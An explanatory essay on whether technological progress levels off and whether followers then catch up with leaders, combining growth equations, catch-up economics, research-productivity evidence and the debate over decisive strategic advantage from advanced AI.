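# Diminishing returns and saturating growth: whether technological progress levels off and rivals converge

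## The argument that slowing growth brings rivals level

A common argument is that technological leads cannot last because no technology improves without limit. The leader's progress has to slow as it nears the limit, while those behind still have room to improve. Once they reach the limit too, nobody is ahead. Economists have used a related argument for decades to explain why poorer countries sometimes grow faster than richer ones. The argument about technological leads also bears on a newer dispute over whether the first country or company to build very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could dominate all the others, and for how long.

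The argument combines two separate claims, that progress levels off and that levelling off makes rivals equal. Rivals can converge without a plateau, as Western Europe and Japan showed when they drew much closer to American productivity in the decades after 1945, while American productivity was still rising. A plateau could also leave rivals as far apart as they were when it began.

### Levels, growth rates and leads

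A level is how good or how large something is at a given moment, such as the distance a car travels on a litre of fuel. A growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, such as 3% a year. When a rich country's growth slows from 2% to 1% a year, its growth rate is low, but its income level is high and still rising.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant. Money in a savings account at 3% interest doubles about every 23 years, however much the account holds. Modern economies have grown in roughly this way. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts growth in output per person at about 2% a year since 1900 in countries at the technological frontier.

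Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises. A bank balance would grow this way if the bank paid a higher interest rate on larger balances, because each increase in the balance would raise the rate. According to the same report, the growth rate of the world economy rose substantially over the past 10,000 years.

Growth saturates when its rate falls towards zero as the level approaches a ceiling. An empty phone, for example, charges quickly at first, then more and more slowly until it stops at 100%. The standard model of this is the logistic curve, or sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential at the start and flat at the end.

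If a second, identical phone is plugged in half an hour after the first, the first phone (the leader) may at some point be at 60% while the second (the follower) is at 20%. The lead ratio, the leader's level divided by the follower's, is then three. A few hours later both phones are full and the ratio is one. Convergence means that the lead ratio falls towards one, and divergence means that it rises. The time lag, how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level, is half an hour at every level, including 100%. The ratio still falls to one because that half hour makes less difference to the charge level as the phones fill up.

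A technology's ceiling is the highest level it can reach, and physics, mathematics or cost may set it. Long-distance communication has already reached a ceiling. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* points out that signals around the Earth reached the speed of light many decades ago. No message travelling along the surface can reach the far side of the planet in less than about 67 milliseconds, whether a superpower or a small island state sends it. Other ceilings are much further off. In *The future of growth*, Magnus Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that computers would hit the theoretical limits of computation within 250 years if they kept doubling in power every two years.

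### Two sources of the argument

The older source of this argument is the economists' catch-up hypothesis, which Moses Abramovitz (1986) states in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*. Under this hypothesis, the lower a country's productivity at the start of any long period, the faster its productivity tends to grow.

In Abramovitz's account, a follower can gain more than a leader from replacing old machinery. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader replaces a 20-year-old machine with the best one on the market. The leader gains 20 years' worth of new knowledge. A follower's 20-year-old machine may already have been 15 years out of date when installed, so the same purchase gains the follower 35 years' worth. If the best machines improve by 2% a year, the leader's new machine is about 49% better than its old one, and the follower's is twice as good. As the follower's machinery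 becomes more modern, it gains less from each replacement, which is why Abramovitz calls the process "self-limiting".

This argument doesn't require a ceiling on technology. Abramovitz's leader grows as fast as new knowledge arrives, perhaps indefinitely, and the followers grow faster until they are close behind. A ceiling strengthens the conclusion because the gap could then close completely. If the best machines had stopped improving 20 years ago, the leader would gain nothing by replacing its machines, while the follower would still gain its 15 years' worth of improvement, or about 35%.

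Abramovitz argues that backward countries have the potential to catch up only if they have enough "social capability": education, experience in running large firms, financial institutions that can raise capital, and openness to new competitors. Popular versions of the argument tend to drop this condition. Abramovitz concedes of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it", which makes the hypothesis harder to refute than it looks, since one can always say that a country that failed to catch up lacked the capability.

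The argument's newer source is the debate about AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other strengths, large enough to allow complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at practically all intellectual work, would have one. Katja Grace summarises the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Leading projects in some past technologies were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A gap of that size matters little when progress is slow, but if progress is accelerating, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

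Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) makes the same point with warships. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, so a ten-year lag could leave a country's whole navy obsolete. If AI made history run ten to a hundred times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, Kokotajlo reasons, a lead of four months to three years would matter as much as a thirty-year lead did then. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that a key argument of the essay was "importantly flawed" and offered a revised version, so the essay's estimate of how likely a decisive strategic advantage is deserves little weight. But a fixed lag still matters more when growth is fast and less when it is slow, and it doesn't matter at all once growth reaches a ceiling.

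The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that fast progress would favour one project so heavily. In a reply that Grace published beside the summary, he objects that new technologies usually spread (diffuse) from their developers to everyone else through trade, copying, hiring or theft. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outpace the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, writing about countries, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

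That dispute is about the period of fast growth. For what comes after it, Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box. Where one pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but the box will fill if one keeps pouring. The full box corresponds to what Bostrom elsewhere calls technological maturity, which Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes as the hypothetical point at which people have invented all major technologies.

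Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) combines the two ideas, though it mostly argues that one country could gain a runaway lead. Davidson supposes that the United States has pulled far ahead in technology and produces 90% of world output. Unless it takes control of new resources, it will at some point "hit the ultimate limits on technology and stop growing". Other countries then catch up, so the lead is temporary. Davidson makes this argument in three sentences and treats the catching-up as obvious, but it depends on several assumptions all being true.

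### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Technology has a ceiling, and the ceiling is the same for every rival.
2. The leader's growth slows as it approaches the ceiling.
3. Followers keep advancing after the leader has slowed.
4. The leader does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

If there is no ceiling, nothing forces the leader to slow down. Two rivals that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same lead ratio forever, and under superexponential growth the one with the higher level pulls further ahead. If ceilings exist but differ between rivals, each rival levels off at its own ceiling and the remaining gap is permanent. Ceilings could differ because costs vary between countries even though the laws of physics don't, and a country with expensive energy may find that the last improvements are never worth their cost. Bostrom's conjecture supports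 the argument only partly. It concerns what humanity as a whole will attain, and Bostrom grants that it could be false, since some technology might be possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to reach.

Growth must slow at some point because nothing can keep doubling below a fixed ceiling, but how late the slowdown would come is an open question. If growth stayed fast until just below the ceiling and then stopped abruptly, followers would still reach the ceiling eventually. But the lead could be at its widest just before it began to close, and rivals would not have had a long period of fading advantage in which to organise against the leader. Growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. Bostrom considers a world that decides to halt technological development, and notes that the decision would have to be global and permanent to hold. If only the leader stopped, followers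 would have no reason to stop at the leader's level and would probably overtake it.

Followers may also stop advancing, because both their own research and their copying can break down. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) models growth in countries that receive technology from abroad but have to build up their own skills. Depending on its policies and starting point, a developing country in the model either keeps pace with the frontier in the long run or stagnates at a minimal level of technology that is unaffected by the frontier. A slowdown by the leader makes no difference to a country that stagnates in this way. Leaders can also deliberately obstruct copying, for instance with export controls, though Davidson thinks a thorough blockade would take a very large and well-coordinated effort.

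The condition that the leader does nothing irreversible is most in doubt in the AI debate. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could conquer or disarm its rivals, or forbid them to do the research that would bring them level, even if its technical lead was due to expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that AI capable of research will compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, with "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession" along the way. If they are right, the period between the leader's breakthrough and the ceiling could last only a few years and still include most of the choices that determine who holds power afterwards.

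Technological maturity might even work against equality. New inventions have often upset established powers, according to the Forethought essay on the trajectory of the future, but at maturity there would be no more inventions to do so. Reaching the limit of technology would let followers catch up technologically, but it could also protect whoever was most powerful at that point, because it would remove one threat to their position.

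### What becomes equal

Much of the disagreement about convergence arises because people don't specify what is supposed to converge. At least three things might converge, and the argument applies better to some than to others.

The argument is easiest to make for technical knowledge. Bostrom defines technology as information that people can pass on and use, as distinct from the objects that embody it. A tractor is physical capital, while the knowledge of how to make tractors is technology. A second country can use a design without taking it away from the first. If there is a best possible engine or algorithm, a follower that finds or copies it has caught up permanently.

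Output per person depends not only on technology but also on machines, skills, institutions and land, and a country can be rich in these without being the technological leader. In the historical estimates that Abramovitz used, Australia produced 86% more per hour worked than the United States in 1870. Abramovitz did not treat Australia as the technological leader, because the figure mainly reflected a small population with abundant land and other natural resources. Even at the ceiling, two countries with identical knowledge would differ in output per person if one had more energy or machines per inhabitant.

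Countries with equal technology, or even equal output per person, can still differ greatly in total power and resources. Luxembourg's output per person exceeds that of the United States, but it is not a rival superpower, because the United States has about 500 times as many people. In Davidson's example, the leader's 90% is a share of total output. Equal technology would reduce that share only to the extent that other countries also had the people, machines and energy to use it.

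For the same reason, Davidson allows one exception to the rule that followers catch up with the leader. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. On Forethought's account, a leader that claimed the rest while still ahead would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources. Followers could later learn everything the leader knew, but they would have only the remaining resources to use it on. William MacAskill makes the same point in *How to make the future better*, and adds that a single company, as well as a country, might gain such a lead.

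## How a lead changes under exponential, accelerating and saturating growth

In the simplest case, two actors develop in isolation. They don't trade with, copy or fight each other, so each one's growth depends only on its own level. If both follow the same growth equation, that equation determines what happens to the lead.

### Three kinds of growth

Under exponential growth, the level after t years is

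A(t) = A₀e^(gt)

where A₀ is the starting level, g is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. Two actors with the same g keep the same lead ratio, because the factor e^(gt) multiplies both levels equally. Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest gives the example of American output eight times as large as British output. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If both keep to that pace, the ratio will still be eight a century from now. An eightfold lead is three doublings, so Britain's time lag is a steady 90 years. The absolute gap, American output minus British output, doubles every 30 years along with everything else.

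For accelerating growth, the same essay uses an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the level (dY/dt = kY²). Its solution is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth. Suppose that k is 0.1 a year, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. Their growth rates start at 11% and 10% a year, and the leader's rises faster because its level is higher. The leader is 10% ahead at the start, 22% ahead after five years and 83% ahead after eight. After nine years it has eleven times as much as the follower. The lead ratio would go on rising without limit, but the equation can't describe anything real for long, since the leader's output becomes infinite after 9.1 years and the follower's after ten.

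Logistic growth does the opposite. Its equation is

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − A/K), which falls steadily from r to zero as the level climbs. The leader is closer to the ceiling, so it always grows more slowly than the follower, and the lead ratio shrinks from the first day.

The two phones charging half an hour apart are an example, if their charge follows logistic curves. When the first phone is at 60% and the second is at 20%, the ratio of charged to uncharged capacity is 1.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which is six times smaller. Under logistic growth that factor of six never changes. While both phones are nearly empty, the first therefore holds almost six times as much charge as the second.

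### The lag rule

The time lag stays constant in all three cases, because the follower passes through every level that the leader passed through, a fixed number of years later. Call the lag τ. The follower's level today is the leader's level τ years ago, so the lead ratio is simply the factor by which the leader has grown in the last τ years:

lead ratio = e^(average growth rate over the lag × lag)

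Growth rates here compound continuously, so growth of 100% a year multiplies the level by 2.7 each year. If the follower is one year behind, the leader is about 2% ahead when it grows at 2% a year, 22% ahead at 20%, and at more than seven times the follower's level at 200%. If the leader stops growing, the follower catches up a year later. The proportional lead widens whenever the leader is growing faster than it was a year earlier, because that earlier rate is the follower's current rate.

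Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses racing cyclists to show how a fixed time lag becomes a larger gap when growth speeds up. A rider who is 30 seconds behind at 10 metres per second is 300 metres behind. Once both riders are going downhill at 20 metres per second, the same 30 seconds is 600 metres. If distance along the road represents the logarithm of income, speed represents the growth rate and the comparison is exact.

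Rafael Latham-Proença derives the rule in a technical note and applies it to poor countries that adopt AI late. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) compares two futures for the same developing country. In one, the country gets a boost to growth from AI at the same time as the richest economies, and in the other it gets the same boost ten years later. The boost builds up over 15 years to 16 percentage points a year. The ratio of income without the delay to income with it rises until year 25, when it reaches e^(0.16 × 10), or about five. The inputs are mostly rough. The 16 points rest on an 18% growth rate borrowed from another model of full automation, and the ten-year lag is a judgement based on how earlier technologies spread.

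After year 25, the ratio depends on which quantity levels off. If the boost stays at 16 points, the ratio stays at five forever, because the growth rate has levelled off while income has not. If the boost fades to zero, the delayed country keeps receiving it for ten years after the other has stopped, and the ratio returns to one. If the boost keeps growing, so does the ratio. Coefficient Giving adds a fourth possibility, that poor countries outgrow rich ones while growth stays high everywhere. That would require the lag to shrink, for instance because poor countries could copy the ideas behind the growth for free.

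Kokotajlo's retracted argument about fast AI progress mistakenly treated a lead counted in ideas that a project has kept secret as a lead counted in years. Kokotajlo corrects this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* by comparing two rivals to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. The lag is harder to keep constant when rivals are not isolated. If nine-tenths of a leader's new ideas come from public research, those ideas help the follower too, and the lag shrinks as progress speeds up.

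A lead can widen without limit even if growth never reaches infinity in finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some growth is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Suppose the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year. If the follower is ten years behind, the leader always grows ten points faster, so the ratio between them grows by 10% a year for as long as the acceleration lasts.

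### The absolute gap on a logistic curve

Under logistic growth the lead ratio falls all the time, but the absolute gap first grows and then shrinks. It peaks when both actors are adding the same amount per year. The amount added per year is greatest at half the ceiling and falls off equally on either side, so the peak comes when the leader is as far above the halfway mark as the follower is below it. That moment lies half a lag after the leader passes halfway. The levels are then

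leader = K/(1 + e^(−rτ/2)) and follower = K/(1 + e^(rτ/2))

and the difference between them is K·tanh(rτ/4). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from zero and flattens out at one.

For the two phones, rτ is the natural logarithm of six, about 1.8, and the peak gap is 42 percentage points, with the phones at 71% and 29%. By then the lead ratio has already fallen from nearly six to about 2.4. Because the gap has grown while the ratio has shrunk, the second phone seems to be falling behind by the first measure and catching up by the second. When the lag is short, the peak gap is close to Krτ/4, which is the top speed multiplied by the lag. When the lag is very long, the peak gap is close to the ceiling itself, because the leader nears the ceiling before the follower has made much progress.

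### Acceleration that runs into a ceiling

A logistic curve never accelerates in the sense that matters here, since its growth rate only falls. A leader who starts 10% ahead on such a curve is never more than 10% ahead. The AI debate concerns growth that speeds up first and hits a limit later. A simple equation for this multiplies hyperbolic growth by the same braking term that the logistic curve uses:

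dA/dt = cA²(1 − A/K)

Suppose that c is 0.1 a year, the ceiling K is 1,000, and the actors again start at 1.1 and 1. The growth rate, cA(1 − A/K), starts at around 10% a year. It peaks at 2,500% a year when the level is 500, and falls to zero at 1,000. Integrating the equation gives the time that an actor needs to climb from one level to another:

time = (1/c) × the change in [ln(A/(K − A))/K − 1/A]

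The follower needs 0.91 years, about eleven months, to climb from 1 to 1.1, and it stays that far behind throughout.

| Years from the start | Leader | Follower | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 8.99 | 4.96 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 74.7 | 9.78 | 7.6 |
| 9.1 | 217 | 10.8 | 20 |
| 9.19 | 984 | 12.0 | 82 |
| 9.5 | 1,000 | 18.9 | 53 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 184 | 5.4 |
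| 10.1 | 1,000 | 984 | 1.02 |
| 10.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The lead looks modest for the first eight years, then grows to a factor of 82 in little more than a year and disappears less than a year after that. The ratio between the two levels peaks when their growth rates are equal, which happens when the levels add up to the ceiling, at about 988 and 12. The lag rule gives the same peak. The leader's growth rate averaged about 485% a year over the preceding 0.91 years, and e^(4.85 × 0.91) is about 82.

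The factor of eighty depends on the chosen ceiling. The follower is at 11 or 12 when the leader shoots up, even if the ceiling is much higher than 1,000, so a ceiling ten times as high gives a peak ratio of nearly 900. The peak ratio also depends on the initial lead. A leader who starts only 1% ahead, with a lag of 36 days, still reaches a lead of about sixfold under the original ceiling.

In this example the rivals do become equal when growth levels off, as expected under the argument for convergence, but first the leader is more than ten times ahead for about eleven months. The follower might also get little warning. After eight years the leader is 81% ahead, and it is still hard to tell from the record whether the ceiling is 1,000 or 10,000, because the leader would be at 8.99 with the lower ceiling and 9.15 with the higher one.

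### When levelling off leaves rivals unequal

The result holds when both actors follow the same curve to the same ceiling, but they also converge if only their speeds differ. If both ceilings are 1,000, a follower that climbs half as fast still eventually approaches that level. If the leader's ceiling is 1,000 and the follower's is 500, the lead ratio settles at two, however small the lag was.

Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, objected that many followers in history never completed the leader's growth curve. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Latham-Proença accepts that assuming a pure lag is probably too optimistic, and that bad infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could leave poor countries with a lower endpoint. In the model, a lower ceiling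 on automation reduces a country's growth rate, so the gap keeps widening. A country that can automate only three-quarters of the tasks that people now do ends up growing at 12.1% a year instead of 18%. As long as those rates last, the lead ratio doubles about every twelve years.

Zhang, Callaert and van Looy (2018), in *The catching-up of Asian and European countries in ICT*, fitted logistic curves to American patents in information technology granted between 1960 and 2014. They gave each follower country two curves, one for imitation and one for its own inventions, each with its own ceiling and growth rate. China and South Korea took off between about 1985 and 1995, later than Japan and the European countries, but grew faster. So these followers did not repeat an earlier country's curve after a fixed delay. The comparison covers take-off dates and growth rates, so it doesn't show whether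 a country that started late and grew quickly will level off as high as the others.

A gap caused by a constant multiplier also remains after growth levels off at a ceiling. Suppose a follower always gets half as much out of every technology as the leader does, for example because its power supply is unreliable. While growth is exponential, this is indistinguishable from a lag in income figures alone. At 2% growth, a country with half the leader's income could be 35 years behind, or it could be fully up to date but half as effective. Once growth reached a ceiling, a country that was only behind would catch up, while one that was half as effective would stay at half the leader's income.

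Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found both effects in the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. They estimated when each technology arrived in a country, which shifts the curve sideways, and how intensively the country used it, which shifts the curve up or down. Non-Western countries used technologies on average 47% as intensively as Western ones. If that difference were permanent, Western countries would still use technologies about twice as intensively on average after every technology had arrived everywhere and stopped improving.

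Ceilings can also depend on what each actor owns. Suppose the two actors in the eightyfold example divide an unclaimed resource in proportion to their levels at the time, and each one's final ceiling is proportional to its share. The leader gets 64% if they divide it after eight years, 99% if they divide it at the peak of the lead, and barely more than half if they wait until year 10.1. Once both actors level off, the ratio between them is the same as it was on the day of the division.

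A lead may also reinforce itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on rivalry in AI, models the gaps between two blocs directly, in logarithms, instead of giving each bloc its own curve. One gap is in the quality of the technology and the other is in how widely each bloc uses it. Each gap may shrink by itself, but better technology encourages wider use, and wider use yields experience that improves the technology. In the simplest version, the lead grows if the product of these two reinforcing effects exceeds the product of the two rates at which the gaps shrink. For example, if each gap alone would shrink by 14% a year (halving in about five years) but also adds 15% of its size to the other every year, the lead grows by about 1% a year.

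Sytsma's equations contain no ceiling on technology, so a growing gap grows forever. Sytsma notes that if catching up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would instead level off at a "very large, but finite" size, and the rivals would still not become equal.

Whether two rivals near a ceiling count as equal can depend on the measure used. Two missile defences might have success rates that follow the same logistic curve towards 100%, with the same factor of six as the two phones. When the better system stops 99 missiles out of 100, the other stops about 94. The lead ratio is 1.05, so by that measure they are nearly level. But one missile gets through the first system and almost six get through the second, and for a city under attack these failures may matter more than the successes. As both success rates approach 100%, the ratio of failures approaches six.

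### Slowing growth without a ceiling

Lagged actors converge only if the growth rate falls to zero, which can happen without any ceiling on the level. Suppose the level is a power of time, A = t^a, with a positive. The growth rate is a/t, which shrinks towards zero while the level rises forever. By the lag rule, the lead ratio between two actors on this curve falls to one. Even so, the absolute gap shrinks to zero only if a is less than one. It stays constant if a is exactly one, when the level rises in a straight line, and grows without limit if a is greater than one.

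Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, place such curves in a single family:

x(t) = x₀(1 + αβt)^(1/β)

Here α is the initial growth rate, and β, which Groth and colleagues call the damping coefficient, sets how quickly the growth rate falls. As β approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential, and at one it is a straight line. As β tends to infinity, the level stops growing. A β of minus one gives hyperbolic growth. For every positive, finite β, the level has no upper limit, but the lead ratio between lagged actors still tends to one. When Groth and colleagues fitted the formula to income per person in rich countries after the Second World War, they found values of β from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. They don't claim that the formula describes the data better than a return to steady exponential growth after a fast recovery.

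American productivity offers stronger evidence of straight-line growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, which economists often use as a measure of technology. With its 1947 level set at 1, American productivity has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but it is 1% growth once the level reaches 2.5. A straight line fitted to the years from 1947 to 1983 predicted the next 36 years well, while an exponential curve fitted to the same years overshot. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's.

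If a follower were 20 years behind on the American line, the absolute gap would stay at 0.5. The leader would be 50% ahead when it stood at 1.5 and 14% ahead when it stood at 4. The relative gap closes much more slowly than it does under a ceiling. On a straight line that starts from zero, the leader's lead falls to 10% only after the follower has grown for ten times as long as the lag.

Growth may not stay on the same straight line, however. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that the yearly step changed size in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. In the later paper's estimates, the American step more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. A lead would widen again after such an increase, because the leader would reach the steeper stretch first. A participant in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* also doubts the line itself, arguing that its better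 fit to recent data owes more to assumptions about random errors than to the shape of growth. Jones and colleagues tried several statistical specifications for the United States and found that the straight line fit better in each, which weakens that objection but does not rule it out.

The same discussion mentions that physics alone could limit growth to a power of time. A civilisation spreading through space can't exceed the speed of light, so the volume and resources it reaches can grow at most with the cube of time. If two civilisations spread at that speed and one starts ten years late, the first has about 3% more volume after a thousand years, although the absolute difference is still growing. This assumes each has its own empty space to expand into. If they start from the same place and the first keeps whatever it reaches, the second finds everything within its reach already taken.

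## Why research yields less as a field advances

The growth curves so far took their equations as given. In growth economics the equation comes from research, which produces improvements that become harder to find as a field advances. Economists usually write this as the idea production function:

(dA/dt)/A = S^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The full version has a constant in front, which only sets the units.

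The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers can divide up the work. If λ is one, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is 3/4, they produce 68% more, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If β is one, the same number of researchers produce half as much growth once the level of technology has doubled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a β of 2.4 for technology as a whole, which means they produce 19% as much growth after the same doubling.

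The ratio of the two exponents determines how much progress extra research buys. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate g_S and technology settles into steady growth at a rate g_A. For g_A to stay constant, the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). That happens when λ·g_S = β·g_A, so

g_A = (λ/β) · g_S

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When research effort grows exponentially, its running total eventually doubles as often as the effort itself, so technology doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4, r is about 0.3, so one doubling of technology takes about three doublings of cumulative research.

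The value of r also affects how far ahead a country or company gets by doing more research than its rivals. If one of two isolated rivals has done ten times as much research as the other, its technology is roughly 10^r times as good, which is a lead of 2 times if r is 0.3 and 25 times if r is 1.4. Steeply diminishing returns therefore keep rivals with unequal research budgets fairly close together, even if both keep improving forever.

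### The evidence from chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested the assumption, common in growth models at the time, that β is zero. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If β were zero, this ratio would stay constant. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wages of highly educated workers. The result therefore includes spending on equipment, and less talented researchers count for less because they earn less.

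Research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked. The last column below is 1/β, which equals r if λ is one.

| Field (United States, except chips) | Research effort | Research productivity | β | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn seed, 1969 to 2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
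| Soybean seed, 1969 to 2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat seed, 1969 to 2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton seed, 1969 to 2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |

At these rates, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace. Research productivity fell faster for chips than in the economy as a whole, by about 7% a year. Chips still have by far the lowest β, because β is that rate of decline divided by the growth rate of the technology, and the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year (the trend known as Moore's law).

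Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in medicine by comparing years of life saved with the number of scientific publications on a disease. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Cotton is also a partial exception, since its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year if the count includes research on pests and weeds as well as on seeds.

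Research productivity also fell across the US economy as a whole. That measure includes growth from new industries, so it would capture any new field that made up for the decline in old ones, as electric power did after steam. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes similar results for German and Chinese firms, but mixed results for Japanese industries and for information services in several countries.

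### The dispute over measurement

Few critics deny that research effort has risen, but they disagree about how to measure what it produced. Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the result for chips depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in crop yields, which have risen in a straight line, by percentage gains but progress in life expectancy by absolute gains.

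Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" What's New Under the Sun adds that the models they were testing do assume that a fixed amount of real resources produces improvements of a fixed size. Those models still predict exponential growth, because the equipment and knowledge available to each researcher improve along with the economy. Percentages are the right measure for leads, since the lead ratio depends on growth rates. American productivity has grown in a roughly straight line, which would imply a β of one if research effort had been constant. Because effort rose steeply, β must be higher, so a given amount of effort has yielded smaller gains even in absolute terms.

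The estimates also depend on which firms are counted. For chips, the fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold, on the most conservative measure, to 352-fold, counting only Intel and its competitor AMD. Nintil suggests that some companies may have got worse at research, rather than ideas getting harder to find. Some research also has goals the figures don't measure, such as drought-resistant crops. But What's New Under the Sun doubts that this could fully explain the result for corn, because the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%.

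Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, even though research may take years to raise productivity and knowledge depreciates. A fixed delay can't explain the downward trend, because if research grows steadily, ignoring the delay changes measured research productivity by the same factor every year. Depreciation is a better objection, because some research then only replaces lost knowledge.

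The most serious challenge concerns the cause of the decline. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses census data on American firms to study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per R&D dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on R&D obtained about 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s about 0.48% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken, but growth from other causes declined, perhaps because firms benefited less from each other's ideas.

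Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. But if they are right, the β of 3.4 for the whole economy partly reflects markets, regulation and other obstacles to growth, so it is a poor guide to how hard research itself has become. It would be an even worse guide to research in a single field such as AI.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

When β is positive, progress gets harder but doesn't stop. If research effort keeps growing, technology grows at r times the rate. With an r of 0.3 and research effort growing at 4.3% a year, technology grows at about 1.3% a year for as long as research can keep expanding.

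Even with a constant number of researchers, the level of technology never stops rising. The idea production function then gives the slowing curves that Groth and colleagues fitted to national incomes, with β as their damping coefficient. If growth starts at 1.5% a year and β is 3.4, after a century the level is 70% higher and growth has slowed to 0.25% a year. After a thousand years, the level is about 3.2 times its starting level. Technology levels off only if research shrinks so fast that the total ever done is finite, for instance because the population falls by a fixed percentage every year.

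Research effort can also grow fast enough to outweigh steeply diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case in which AI makes research effort grow about fivefold a year for a decade. With a β of 2.4, it calculates that technology would still become about 50 times as productive, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

Economists assume that the idea production function has no ceiling, and data from far below a ceiling would do little to show that they were wrong. Whether to expect a ceiling depends on where ideas come from. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models research as a search in which each attempt draws a technique at random from a distribution, and only the best technique found so far matters. After a thousand attempts, the chance that the next one sets a record is one in 1,001. Records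 become rare whatever the distribution, but the size of the improvements depends on the distribution's upper end.

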